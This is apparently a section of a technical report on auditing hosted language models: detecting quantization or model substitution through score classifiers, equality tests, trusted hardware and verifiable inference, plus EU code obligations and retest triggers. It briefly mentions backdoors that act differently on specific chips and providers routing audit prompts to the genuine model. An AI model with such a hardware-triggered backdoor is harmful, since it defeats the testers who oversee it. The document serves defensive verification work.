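Hosting companies often serve models at low precision. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Fifteen advertise 8-bit floating point, eight advertise 4-bit, four advertise a 16-bit format, and ten don't state a format. Going by these listings, an evaluation of the 16-bit weights tests the format used by at most 14 of the 37.

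### Identifying the format and chip of a hosted model

The tiny numerical differences that let an attacker target one chip can also help a customer identify that chip. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) prompted language models to produce random words and collected the scores they gave to possible next tokens. They split each score into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a classifier to recognise each platform's patterns in these bits. Training the classifier requires examples from every candidate platform, at about 60,000 tokens each.

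| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One of four number formats, same model as in training | 99.5% to 100% | 25% |
| One of 18 combinations of GPU, 16-bit format and calculation routine | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| One of 16 combinations, through the serving program SGLang | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| One of four number formats, model not seen in training | 22.7% to 60.3% | 25% |

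The first three rows apply to openly released models, which an auditor can run on rented machines to collect examples. In the second row, the classifier identified every bfloat16 set-up correctly, and all its errors were on float16 set-ups, where accuracy was 64% to 74%. The last row is closer to the case of a closed model such as GPT or Claude. One result in that row is below chance, so the method isn't reliable enough to support an accusation.

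Some platforms are indistinguishable even when the weights are known. In their image experiments, Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, or one version of NVIDIA's CUDA software from another, because the calculations gave the same results. This is fairly harmless for a tester, since a backdoor couldn't behave differently on platforms whose calculations match.

Batch size is a bigger problem because it changes the scores so much that the auditor needs separate examples for each common size, and a busy service changes its batch size constantly. A provider can also defeat the method by adding a little noise to the scores or withholding them. The experiments on number formats used the 256 highest scores per token. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace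 for hosted models, returned any scores, and those returned between 5 and 20 per token.

### Comparing a hosted model's text with reference weights

If the service returns only text, the customer can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. In Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. It then computes

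D = A + R − 2B

A is the average number of matches between two answers from the API, R is the average between two answers from the reference model, and B is the average between one answer from each. Suppose A and R are both 12 and B is 9. Then D = A + R − 2B = 6, which suggests the models differ. If they were the same, B would also be about 12 and D would be near zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the tester repeats the calculation many times with both sets of answers drawn from the reference model.

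With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected altered models, including quantized (8-bit and 4-bit) and watermarked ones, with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much worse at telling float16 from float32. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and it flagged 11. At their 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag only one or two by chance. But the test doesn't show whether quantization, a software error or something else caused a difference.

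The same test worked much less well in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). On smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time and often only about 5%, which is the false-alarm rate. On larger models, it failed when the quantized version supplied only a fifth of the answers. The two studies used similar prompts and answer lengths, so it isn't clear why their results differ this much. Before relying on a clean result, a customer should therefore run the test on a local quantized copy of the same model to measure how often it detects the quantization.

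Cai and colleagues found that other text checks did no better. Classifiers trained to tell the text of 8-bit models from that of the originals were right 49% to 52% of the time, and benchmark scores were usually too close to separate the two. Exact comparison would flag honest providers too, because even with randomness switched off, outputs from commercial services never fully matched those of a local copy.

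Several newer audits are good at detecting a different model but deliberately tolerate changes in precision. *KBF* (2026) reports detecting all 155 substitutions it tested across 16 endpoints, with no false alarms on the 16 unchanged ones. Mei and colleagues count 8-bit and 4-bit integer versions as legitimate. On short answers, their audit flagged the eight endpoints advertising 4-bit floating point at most 1.3% of the time. Passing such an audit is decent evidence that the provider is using the named model, but gives almost no indication of which quantized version it is.

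Well-chosen prompts can make a substituted model easier to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether an auditor could tell when a 4-bit model had replaced a 16-bit one. With a prompt that had many plausible answers, the test flagged 42% of the 4-bit model's responses, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. With a more predictable prompt, it flagged only 6%. If the provider used the 4-bit version for a tenth of requests, the auditor would need about 72 queries with the better prompt to detect it. The model had only 0.6 billion weights, and the study found that how well the test works depends on both the model and the prompt.

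A dishonest provider can also recognise likely audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model. This is harder when the audit prompts look like the customer's ordinary traffic. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software check available to customers works reliably against a determined provider.

### Proof with the provider's help

Stronger checks require the provider's cooperation. One option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can produce a signed report of the software and weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model this way on an H100. It processed about 3% fewer tokens per second than without the protection when handling 64 simultaneous requests, and 15% fewer when handling one. The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider, and needs a list of approved digests to compare with the report.

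A verifier can also recompute some of the answers. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider commits to a specification that includes the weights, number format, sampling settings and random seed, and the verifier checks whether the answers fit it. Because the check has to allow for harmless numerical noise, it might miss a change of chip that changes the outcome of a very close decision, like those Möller and colleagues constructed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes this allowance. If the provider also reports the hardware, software, division of work between chips and batch size, the verifier can reproduce the result exactly and pass or fail it.

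*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to give customers a proof that the provider ran the configuration it committed to. Customers could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the provider's weights. The proof would refer to a published identifier that commits the provider to particular weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rules. The number format would stay secret, so customers wouldn't learn whether the model used 4 or 16 bits. They could link the proof to test results only if whoever tested the model published the results under the same identifier.

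### What the EU code and providers' practice cover

Developers can voluntarily use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A company that quantizes a small open model for its own use isn't the chapter's intended audience, but it can still use the chapter's ideas.

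One of the chapter's recitals says that risk assessment should include, as far as providers can reasonably foresee, the surrounding software and "the computing resources available at inference time", because these can change how well safeguards work. Providers who sign also agree to run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. These points can be defined by time, development stage, user access or the computing power used to run the model, among other things. The list of examples is open-ended but doesn't mention number format.

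Signatories must also reassess their safety framework if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become "materially less effective". A quantized release that refuses far fewer dangerous requests would seem to qualify. But the provider would reassess only after noticing the problem, and the provision doesn't itself require anyone to compare the quantized model with the original. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement of the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026.

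Hosting companies disclose little about changes to their models. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of them about suspected changes in 2025. Fireworks AI and xAI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A customer who needs a tested configuration should therefore have the contract specify it, including the number format, and require notice before any change.

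### When to test again

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Number format of the weights, activations or KV cache | The full audit |
| Quantization tool, settings or calibration data | A digest comparison, then the full audit if the new file differs |
| Adapter added, removed or updated | The full audit with the adapter attached, on the original and quantized base |
| Backend, compiler or batching settings | A differential test of the old and new set-ups with the same weights |
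| Chip, or the mode in which it runs | The same differential test |
| Fine-tuning or a repair | The full audit, including tests of the full-precision model |

If a digest comparison shows that a new version of the quantization tool produces exactly the same file, earlier test results still apply. When a library such as bitsandbytes quantizes the model in memory, this works only if the operator also computes a digest of the quantized weights there. If a new chip or backend gives identical scores on a set of stored prompts, that is reassuring, but only for those prompts.

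An operator can enforce these rules automatically. The test record lists the digests of the weights and adapter, the software versions, the settings and the chip, and the server won't start if its list doesn't match a tested one. CoSAI's signed property claims are a way to attach the test results to the model's digest, so that a different team can check them before deployment.

Customers of a hosted model usually can't see such changes, but they can watch for signs of them. Chauvin and colleagues' method sends the single letter "x" every hour, asks for one token in reply and compares the average scores from one day to the next. This costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Over more than four months, the method found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four of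 the suspected changes were in openly released models.

The method can't distinguish a new number format from a new chip or new weights, so an alert is a reason to repeat the differential test. If an endpoint returns no scores, the customer has to rely on the provider's notices and repeat the test at regular intervals.
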